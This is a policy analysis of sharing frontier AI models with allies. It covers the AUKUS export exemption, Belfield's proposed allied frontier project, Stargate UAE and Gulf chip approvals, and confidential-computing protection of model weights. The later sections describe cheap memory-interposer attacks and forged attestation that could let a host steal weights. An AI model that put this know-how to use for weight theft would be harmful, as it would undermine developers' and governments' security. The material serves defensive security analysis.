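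The exemption applies only if the sender and recipient are both "authorized users", meaning parties that the governments have approved, and the item is not on an Excluded Technology List, according to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*. PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions* reports that the State Department estimated the list would rule out about 18% of licence requests for Australia and Britain. A request for a routine spare part counts the same as one for an advanced sensor in that percentage, so it is a poor measure of how much sensitive work still needs a licence. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the list still covered too many items critical to AUKUS, the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported.

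The final rule took effect on 30 December 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it clarified that national government departments in Britain and Australia qualify but left the excluded list unchanged. In May 2026 the three defence ministers promised to narrow the list. They also chose equipment for undersea drones as Pillar II's first "Signature Project", with delivery from 2027, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting*.

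None of this guarantees access to commercial frontier models. The ITAR exemption covers military items, which the State Department licenses, but the Commerce Department sent the June 2026 letter that cut off access to Fable and Mythos.

### Belfield's shared frontier project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies pool money and chips to train frontier models together. He suggests Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and EU or NATO members such as France and the Netherlands. The companies could include OpenAI, Anthropic, the large cloud providers, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. He would exclude China because of the risk of espionage.

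The members would first agree on a pilot. The project would commit to buying the next generation of chips, because other buyers would already have ordered the current one. It would build a cluster, train one frontier model with thorough safety testing, and then decide whether to pay for a larger round. Belfield expects such a decision every one to two years.

The project could host the finished model centrally for its members, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. The proposal compares the second option to a central plant that supplies enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. A new international agency would check that the licensed bodies neither copied the model nor gave it dangerous abilities.

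The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. Belfield aims for protection against hostile states, which means RAND's security level 4 or 5. He acknowledges that staff could have to work in windowless rooms without personal devices, undergo intrusive vetting and get permission to travel. Many AI researchers would hate this, and he expects recruitment and the pace of research to suffer.

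The project would depend on control of chips. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that meet common safety and security standards, which goes well beyond what today's supply-chain alliances require. Belfield suggests that joining this agreement might be a condition for joining the project. If the pilot succeeded, manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project for a time. He stresses that nobody would ban private frontier training, but a company that couldn't buy the chips would be in nearly the same position as if it were banned.

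Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely American one on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide acceptance as fair | Allied | American | Private |
| Protection against theft | American | Allied | Private |
| Thorough safety testing before release | Allied | American | Private |
| No harmful race with rivals | Allied | Private | American |
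| Low risk of violent conflict | Allied | Private | American |
| Little danger that the owner misuses the AI | Allied | Private | American |
| Chance of actually happening | Private | American | Allied |

The allied project scores best in five of the seven rows, but these are one researcher's judgements, and some of them overlap. For instance, a project that avoids a race with rivals is also more likely to be peaceful. The plan's good scores for safety and misuse depend partly on having several decision-makers. Yet Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and only notify or consult its allies, who could object or leave but would have much less control than if they had a vote.

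### How far the F-35 comparison holds

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a better comparison, because frontier AI has obvious military uses and the F-35 programme admits allies but not adversaries. The United States leads the programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and partner countries fall into three tiers according to how much they paid. Countries in higher tiers got more technology, better chances to bid for work and earlier access to the aircraft.

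Britain, the only first-tier partner, paid about $2 billion towards development. Italy and the Netherlands formed the second tier, paying about $1 billion and $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey made up the third tier, paying $100 million to $200 million each. Together the partners covered less than a tenth of development costs. Belfield puts the initial research and development at $400 billion, but that is closer to American estimates for developing the aircraft and buying the whole US fleet. Development alone cost well under $100 billion, so the programme is a weaker precedent than he suggests for sharing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars.

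The partners' companies competed for contracts instead of receiving fixed national shares, and British firms make about 15% of each aircraft by value, including the rear fuselage. Partners did not get the source code, which the Pentagon said in 2009 it would withhold from all of them, even Britain. They therefore depend on the United States for software upgrades. They also need up-to-date files that the aircraft uses to match radar signals to threats, and Britain and Australia prepare theirs at a shared laboratory on an American air base in Florida.

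An allied AI project would probably look similar. The United States would keep the training code and methods and supply new versions, while its partners would use the result. But a partner would need the designs to modify an F-35, and factories and thousands of suppliers as well to build another. If it has a model's weights, it can copy them in minutes onto a disk the size of a phone and retrain the model without the original code.

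Expelling a partner would also be less effective if it already had a copy of the model. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey had not yet taken its aircraft home, so the United States kept them. If Turkey had instead held an unencrypted copy of a model, expulsion would have denied it only later versions. An allied project that wanted as much control as the United States has over the F-35 would have to host the model centrally or rely on encrypted copies.

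Work shares don't transfer easily to AI either. A country can gain manufacturing skills by building a fuselage section, but a single training run has no obvious equivalent. Allies could supply electricity, chips, data or testers without learning how to train a frontier model. Since copying a model costs nothing and partners wouldn't have to wait for a factory, the order in which they got access would be a political choice, limited only by the chips available to run the model.

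### Objections and replies

Belfield argues that the United States has reason to share because it needs its allies' money, chip industries, researchers and power stations. If Washington excluded them, they could build a rival project and withhold what they supply. He concedes that this threat is weak, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent. As he notes, Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists during the war, and afterwards the United States denied them access to the bomb.

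The argument from cost has also weakened. Belfield expected that by 2030 a training run of 10²⁹ operations might be possible, using tens of millions of chips and costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if large improvements in algorithms upset that trend. By Anthropic's account, most of its 2026 models took less than a thousandth as many operations to train. Judging by AUKUS, allies would do better to offer data and test conditions that the United States lacks. That is a good reason to share a submarine detector, but it may not be enough to earn allies a place in a frontier project.

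More members would also mean more routes for theft. Suppose that each site holding the weights has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a year, independently of the others. With eight sites, the chance of at least one theft is about 15% (1 − 0.98⁸). If one of the eight is careless and has a 10% chance, the total rises to 22%. These numbers are invented, but the risk grows with the number of sites holding the weights, so the choice between central hosting and licensed copies matters more than the number of members.

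Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, and that American agencies would guard the clusters. He recalls Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, but points out that several Americans spied on it too. This is a decent answer for a centrally hosted model, but it doesn't help much with licensed copies abroad or the know-how that visiting engineers would take home. Those engineers would also need a lasting exemption from the deemed-export rules, since a letter like the June 2026 one could otherwise bar them from their own project overnight.

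Belfield accepts that the plan would concentrate power by reducing perhaps four frontier projects to one. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating the field, and that a project answerable to several democracies, with oversight by Congress and the courts, is safer than a few companies or a single government. But cheaper training weakens the claim that concentration is inevitable, and Chinese developers would remain outside the project. The plan also depends on a clear lead, so that developers don't have to rush safety testing, but even openly downloadable models trail the frontier by less than a year.

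Allies would be most vulnerable after they had closed their own projects and promised their chips to the shared one. Their right to leave would then be of little use, because they would have no projects of their own to return to. An ally would do better to secure a licensed copy of the model and guaranteed notice of any cut-off before it contributed anything, while Washington still needed its signature.

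## American AI in Gulf data centres

Belfield wanted an allied project to keep its clusters in the United States, but American companies are building some of their largest foreign clusters in the Gulf, which has ample money and energy. The main case is Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. OpenAI is supposed to keep control of its models, but the machines will be in a building it does not own. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, though Washington named it a Major Defense Partner in 2024.

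### The campus in late 2026

President Trump attended the unveiling of the plan in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt campus powered by nuclear, solar and gas. A week later OpenAI announced the first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and gives 2026 as the start date for the first 200 megawatts. Some months later, G42 was still discussing the other 4 gigawatts with American cloud companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

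The National (2025) reported that in December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026. The builders missed that date, though the delay was short for a project in a war zone. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that G42's subsidiary Khazna announced on 8 December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings for this stage. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines before customers use them. The finished buildings provide 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts.

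Saudi Arabia has a parallel project under Humain, a company backed by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and said in September that it was on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). It was also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, so much of this capacity is still only planned.

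### How many chips Washington has approved

| Date | Recipient | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips |
| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies | Chips for use in the UAE without a licence, with no stated limit |

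Microsoft's licences count chips in units of the A100, a chip from 2020, according to an AFP report in The New Arab, *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. Fortune (2025) reported the figure as more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, including the advanced GB300. One GB300 does the work of several A100s, so the number of new chips could be far smaller than 60,000.

The November approvals, which Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, were also small compared with the building plans. A gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, about a third of the capacity of the two finished buildings. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips* reported that Humain had announced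 plans for 600,000 Nvidia chips with Elon Musk's xAI. Humain's licence covered less than 6% of that number.

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped counting the advanced chips that approved buyers bring into the UAE. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI import them without a licence. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, may do the same, but state-owned companies and government contractors may not. Anyone else can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The rule covers only the UAE, so Saudi Arabia's Humain does not benefit.

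G42 and Core42 are on the list too, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027. They must apply again if they haven't become "U.S. companies" by then, and the rule doesn't define that phrase. Moving a company's registration to Delaware would be easy but change little, since G42's controlling figure is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

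### The published safeguards

The first safeguard is that the data centre's landlord will not operate it. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will run the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. The operator's staff would normally hold the administrator accounts and decide what software the machines load, which should make it hard for G42 to copy a model over the network. This arrangement protects less against someone who can enter the machine hall, and the partners have not published who will control entry.

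Customers are also supposed to pass a check. The US Commerce Department said in 2025 that the campus's computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, and that both governments would work on know-your-customer rules, which are identity checks like those banks make. These rules matter because a Chinese company that can rent chips in Abu Dhabi doesn't need to smuggle them out.

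Since 19 November 2026, a general American rule has covered such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for data centres anywhere in the world that supply a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. Companies approved on the July list must also follow the rule, because they still have to obey rules about how they use the chips.

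According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 weights rule, so a Chinese customer just under the limit could still train a useful model, though slowly. Data centres networked to work as one count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by renting a little from each building. A front company with Emirati owners is harder to deal with, because the rule then depends on how carefully the operator checks its customers.

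The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 had already accepted conditions in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the accompanying agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The embassy doesn't give the terms, so it is unclear whether a data centre could use Chinese-made security cameras or power controllers, which an intruder might exploit.

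G42 will keep American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with guidance from both governments. It lists physical and electronic access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and segregation of the regulated systems. It says these controls are aligned with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures, which commits it to less than certification would. FedRAMP High, which the 2025 weights rule would have required, uses the same catalogue but adds a yearly outside check. G42 also doesn't explain who screens its staff or what would disqualify an applicant.

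The last published measure is a "Common Operating Picture", meant to let American officials see where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 says it intends to track use cryptographically, down to the token. The embassy first describes the system as a pilot, then writes as though it already tracks every token. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the plan and called it voluntary, which leaves open what the US government could do if G42 switched the system off.

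Such tracking could expose an unknown customer or a suspicious volume of requests. But a signed record that an account used a billion tokens doesn't show what the tokens were for. It also wouldn't show someone copying the weights from a disk, because that uses no tokens.

### The secret terms

Commerce made the November 2025 licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said it would monitor compliance continuously. It has not published the requirements. Microsoft said its own licences carried strict cybersecurity and national-security conditions but did not describe them. Even the Middle East Institute, which strongly supports the projects, asked Commerce in January 2026 to publish its conditions so that other companies would know what to build.

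The July rule made G42's obligations less clear. A licence condition plainly binds the company that holds the licence, but for now G42 no longer needs one. BIS did not say in the rule whether the earlier conditions still apply to chips that arrive without a licence. It does keep an export control officer in the UAE who can investigate diversion.

The American AI Exports Program might have set common terms. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. Each package must include measures to secure the models, but the order lets companies propose their own and sets no minimum standard, such as one of RAND's security levels.

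No export rule covers model weights either. When BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it also deleted the entry for model weights, Morrison Foerster notes. OpenAI could therefore install a frontier model in Abu Dhabi without a licence under that entry or the security conditions that went with it. Commerce could still intervene by letter, as it did with Anthropic.

### Will frontier weights be in Abu Dhabi?

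OpenAI did not say in its announcement where it would keep its weights. It promised to make ChatGPT available across the UAE, but it could do that from servers in Virginia. When Reuters asked about the campus in September 2026, OpenAI replied only that it was making "good progress".

Any model that runs on the campus will have its weights there, at least in the accelerators' memory, because a chip has to read the weights again for every token. If a 1-terabyte model stayed in America and its weights crossed the ocean over a 10-gigabit line, each token would take about 13 minutes. The campus does seem intended to run models. According to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 says it will provide "low-latency inferencing", and OpenAI would have little need for a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi if it were only relaying questions to Texas.

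OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models it will run on the campus, though the choice matters a great deal for security. It might install its newest model there, or keep that one in the United States and use the campus for older and smaller models.

Microsoft has said more about its own data centres in the UAE. Its president, Brad Smith, said in November 2025 that the company used its chips there to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's advanced models, along with open-source models and its own, The New Arab reported. Taken literally, this means weights from at least two leading American developers were already in the country. But Smith may have been speaking loosely, and he didn't name the models or say whether they were encrypted. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* notes that he also sits on G42's board, so he is not a neutral source on how safe the arrangement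 is.

### The case for building there

Supporters point first to the Gulf's money and electricity. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, some of it in Stargate's American data centres. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, says he doesn't know how anyone wins the AI race without partners who have capital and energy. Cisco has an interest as a partner in the campus, but the argument is reasonable. Gulf power is limited, though. At full size, the campus could use electricity equivalent to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

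The strategic argument is that the Gulf will build data centres anyway, and the United States is better off if they run on American chips under American rules. The Middle East Institute adds that Gulf sites could serve customers in Asia and Africa who might otherwise choose Chinese systems. The UAE's ambassador in Washington says his country is "all in on American tech" and isn't hedging. An ambassador has an interest in saying so, but the UAE has made a real sacrifice if it has cut its AI ties with China, its largest trading partner.

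This is a good argument for selling chips and hosted access, but a much weaker one for storing the best models' weights on site. A hospital in Nairobi that gets its answers from Abu Dhabi will seldom need the newest model. When it does, sending the request to an American server adds a fraction of a second to an answer that takes several seconds.

### The case against

Insiders are the most direct worry. Thousands of people have worked on the buildings, and technicians will go in and out for as long as the site runs. OpenAI can vet its own engineers, but the landlord's electricians and guards may answer to G42. RAND has warned about countries whose intelligence services have acted against companies on their own soil. That warning is relevant to any foreign host, and here the head of the landlord company is also the state's security chief. If he wanted access, he might be able to get it without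 hacking, by ordering an inspection, delaying visas for American staff or threatening the power supply. His ability to do this is not evidence that he would, but people planning security for frontier weights have to assume that a host's intentions can change.

Chip diversion seems a smaller danger at a site like this. Advanced accelerators come in heavy, liquid-cooled racks, and an American operator would probably notice if many were missing. The risk is higher for chips that go to G42 or government agencies elsewhere in the country, where there may be no American company monitoring them.

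The United States also loses leverage as the site fills with chips. Once a shipment is delivered, the Commerce Department can refuse only later shipments, repairs and software updates. The first Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the ambassador. G42's April 2027 deadline has the same limit, because an expired approval stops new shipments but doesn't bring back chips already delivered. Chips age quickly, so the threat of withholding the next generation gives the United States some leverage for as long as the UAE wants to stay near the frontier. That threat would help little in a dispute over model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

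### Drones and data centres

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported in September that Amazon could not restart several of the damaged sites.

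The strikes caused permanent data loss as well as a long outage. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently, and customers keep copies in more than one. AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. In Bahrain, the attacks damaged several zones and effectively took the whole region offline. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that copies in neighbouring zones offer little protection against an enemy who can hit all of them. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

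Iran has threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

By September, Emirati officials were revising the plan, six people told Reuters. The first phase would continue with some added protection against air attack, but the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, interceptors, jamming equipment and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the project's details under review.

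A strike would threaten the chips far more than the models. OpenAI could replace a destroyed copy of its weights in minutes because it has others. Reuters puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion, so the first 200 megawatts represent about $6 billion of buildings and equipment if costs are proportional, and replacing the chips could take a long time. A strike could also help a thief, because guards leave a burning building and salvage crews carry out damaged machines. Disks keep their contents without power, so any weights stored on them at such a site should always be encrypted.

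Spreading the campus across several sites protects the computing capacity but makes theft easier, because each site that holds the weights is another place to steal them from and needs its own guards and vetted staff. OpenAI could avoid most of this by keeping its strongest models out of the network, or at one hardened site, and running weaker models at the rest. A ministry in Abu Dhabi that relied on the strongest model would then need a backup hosted outside the Gulf, which it would access remotely during a war.

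## Protecting a model while it runs on someone else's machine

Encryption can protect a model's weights while they are sent abroad and stored there, but an accelerator needs the decrypted weights to compute an answer. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges them too immature for AI models. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere inside a machine that may belong to someone else. Confidential computing is meant to make them readable to the machine's chips but not to its owner.

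Confidential computing protects a model well against a hacker who breaks into the server over a network, but poorly against someone who can open the server's case. In 2025 two academic teams bypassed it with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks.

### The processor and the accelerator

An Nvidia accelerator can't by itself protect a model, because it depends on the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, to run the software that sends it data. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP each create a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the server's administrator never has. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects a single program in a similar way.

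Nvidia added matching features to its accelerators with the H100. It publishes little about how they work, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of this by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. In confidential mode, the H100 reserves most of its memory as a protected region that the host can't read. It also hides nearly all its control registers, and 99.78% returned zero when the team scanned them from the host. Another 1,042 fields still returned values, and Nvidia has not documented what most of them do.

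The H100 does not encrypt its memory. It relies on the difficulty of reaching memory chips sealed in the same package as the processor. The fast links between H100s, called NVLink, are also unencrypted, which matters because a frontier model needs several accelerators. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both, although its team could not test this because no cloud company yet offered Blackwell chips in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, have since measured encrypted NVLink traffic on the B200, so at least the link encryption works in practice.

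### One session, step by step

Suppose an American developer wants to run its model on a server in a foreign data centre.

1. The session depends on a key from the factory. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each accelerator and issues a certificate for it, and Intel and AMD do much the same for their processors. The developer has to trust that nobody copied these secrets. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that the processor's maker knows either the signing key or the secret behind it. A spy inside the maker, or a government that could compel it, might therefore be able to impersonate its chips.

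2. When the server starts, each piece of firmware checks the signature on the next before running it. The chips also record a hash, or checksum, of each piece. The developer has to trust firmware that is mostly closed to outsiders, and a flaw in properly signed firmware will pass every check.

3. The accelerator signs a report containing up to 64 such measurements. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues studied, software inside the protected virtual machine checks this report. It follows the certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate, asks Nvidia whether any have been revoked, and compares the hashes with a list that Nvidia supplies. Nvidia thus made the chip, signed the firmware and wrote the answer sheet.

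4. The processor signs its own report, which covers the software in the protected virtual machine. The developer's key server checks it in the same way, relying on Intel or AMD.

5. The key server then releases the key to the weights. The virtual machine has created a temporary pair of keys and put the public one in its signed report. The key server uses that public key to encrypt the weights' key, so that only this virtual machine can open it. The developer has to trust the key server and everyone who can edit its rules.

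6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again with a key it shares with the accelerator. The accelerator fetches them through ordinary memory, decrypts them into its protected region and starts answering questions. At this point the developer depends on the program not to leak the weights and on both chips to keep the host out.

According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), TDX ultimately depends on trust in Intel's supply chain and firmware, and SEV-SNP depends on trust in AMD's built-in security processor and key service. A chip altered at the factory could pass all of these steps.

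Gu and colleagues found some leaks in the traffic between the two chips. The H100 encrypts the contents of commands but not their labels, so a host could see what kind of operation was running and perhaps reorder or repeat commands. The team found no way to read the weights. But it could not fully examine CUDA, the closed Nvidia software that normally moves weights to the accelerator, so its results are only partly reassuring.

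### The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs

In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, published a general design for such a system, covering deployment both in the cloud and on a customer's own premises. The design centers on a small "loader" program, the only software that handles decrypted weights. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer, the host and the user can all read its source code. Each can also compile the code and check that the result matches the program in use, provided the build process gives identical results every time. One loader can run many models, so auditors would not have to audit it again for each new model.

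Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places for the key server. The host's cloud service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. Running the server on the developer's own machine avoids that danger, but the developer must build a secure key service and expose it to a network. The third option is to generate and keep the key inside the protected area itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for security levels 4 and 5 as effectively requiring this third option.

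The third option protects the key from thieves at the developer's headquarters. But if the key never leaves the host's server in a foreign building, the developer can no longer cut off access to the model by withholding the key. To keep this control, the developer would have to hold a second key at home and require both.

The developer also has to keep its list of approved loaders up to date. If it finds a flaw in an old version but leaves it on the list, an attacker can run that version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw.

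Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's work on the design. The design's loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed, and Anthropic may later add a limit on outgoing data. Anthropic said it would rely on its computing suppliers for physical security because methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. It called the work early research and did not promise a product.

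Public deployments since then mostly protect the customer's data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service, Model Vault Encrypted, that hides prompts and responses from the company operating the servers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* is an engineering proposal that comes closer to meeting the needs of a model's owner. It would ship encrypted weights that can be used only on a machine that has passed attestation. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services of this kind by mid-2027. Google's on-premises Gemini is perhaps the closest existing example of a leading developer trusting confidential computing to protect its weights in a customer's building.

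### The effect on speed

Performance is no longer a good reason to avoid confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators and Intel TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but their method is sound and they report unfavorable results too.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
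| Answering questions, one accelerator, well configured | Under 1% |
| Answering questions, four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| Answering questions, eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |
| Answering questions with poorly suited software or settings | 30–40% |

The slowdown comes almost entirely from communication. Protection adds at least 12 microseconds to each command the processor sends to the accelerator, and producing one token can take many commands. In one test with about 181 commands per step, protection increased the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one batch, protection increased the time only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

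Loading the weights is slower than usual but tolerable. The encrypted connection to each accelerator carries about 10 gigabytes a second. A 1-terabyte model divided among eight accelerators would take about 13 seconds to load if all eight connections ran at full speed at the same time.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025), an earlier test on the H100, found less than 1% extra delay for a mid-sized model with long inputs. The higher figure for training matters mainly to partners that want to retrain a model on shared hardware.

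### The physical attacks of 2025

All three 2025 attacks exploit the connection between the processor and its ordinary memory. The researchers placed a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Products tested | What the researchers obtained | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, including reading and writing under SGX | Under €50 |
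| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The key that signs SGX attestations | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | An Intel key that certifies other attestation keys; signing keys from software in an AMD protected virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack's interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then silently redirects some memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. The cost figure comes from KU Leuven. Jo Van Bulck, a professor there, said the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

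WireTap and TEE.fail, both led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, are attacks that only observe memory traffic. They work because Intel's and AMD's server processors produce the same encrypted text each time the same value is stored at the same address, so someone who watches long enough can learn to recognise values without breaking the encryption. WireTap obtained its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

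Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have this weakness because it varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up on servers to protect far more memory. The old design covered 512 megabytes and the new one covers up to a terabyte, roughly what a frontier model needs.

The attack's low cost may be the most worrying part. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of eavesdropping at around $170,000, and companies that relied on the technology had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could manage it. The Intel machine in the attack also had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status, so installing every update would not have made its owner any safer.

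### How a forged processor report exposes the accelerator

None of the three attacks broke an Nvidia chip, but Chuang and colleagues still got past Nvidia's attestation. They presented a report from an accelerator in a different computer as their own and ran their program without any protection.

This worked because the accelerator's report shows only that a genuine Nvidia chip in confidential mode exists somewhere. The developer relies on the processor's report to show that the software requesting the key is the approved loader and that the loader has checked the accelerator beside it. A host that can forge the processor's report can replace the loader with a program that saves the weights to disk. In the session described above, the virtual machine decrypts the weights before the accelerator receives them, so the thief would not need to own an accelerator.

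Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement that would avoid this, in which the accelerator would obtain the key itself and the processor would only pass along encrypted weights. But Nvidia's current system can't operate without the processor's protected virtual machine, according to Gu and colleagues, so a developer can trust the accelerator only as far as it trusts the processor.

Chuang and colleagues could also use their stolen key to sign false reports on any processor, so a thief doesn't have to touch the guarded server. He can buy a similar server second-hand, extract its key at home and ask the developer for the weights. A key server that accepts any genuine Intel chip would send them.

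### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption, whose limits it had described in a 2021 paper, and that it would not register the attacks as vulnerabilities. It took the same position on the newer attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope for SEV-SNP.

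The companies have a point, since both had published these limits years earlier. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mostly wants protection from hackers, other customers and curious administrators, and it can rely on the cloud company's guards to prevent physical attacks. But the limits were easier to accept when physical attacks seemed difficult. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) describes the excluded category as "sophisticated physical attacks" and gives microscope probing as an example, but an attack using a €50 circuit board is much less sophisticated than that.

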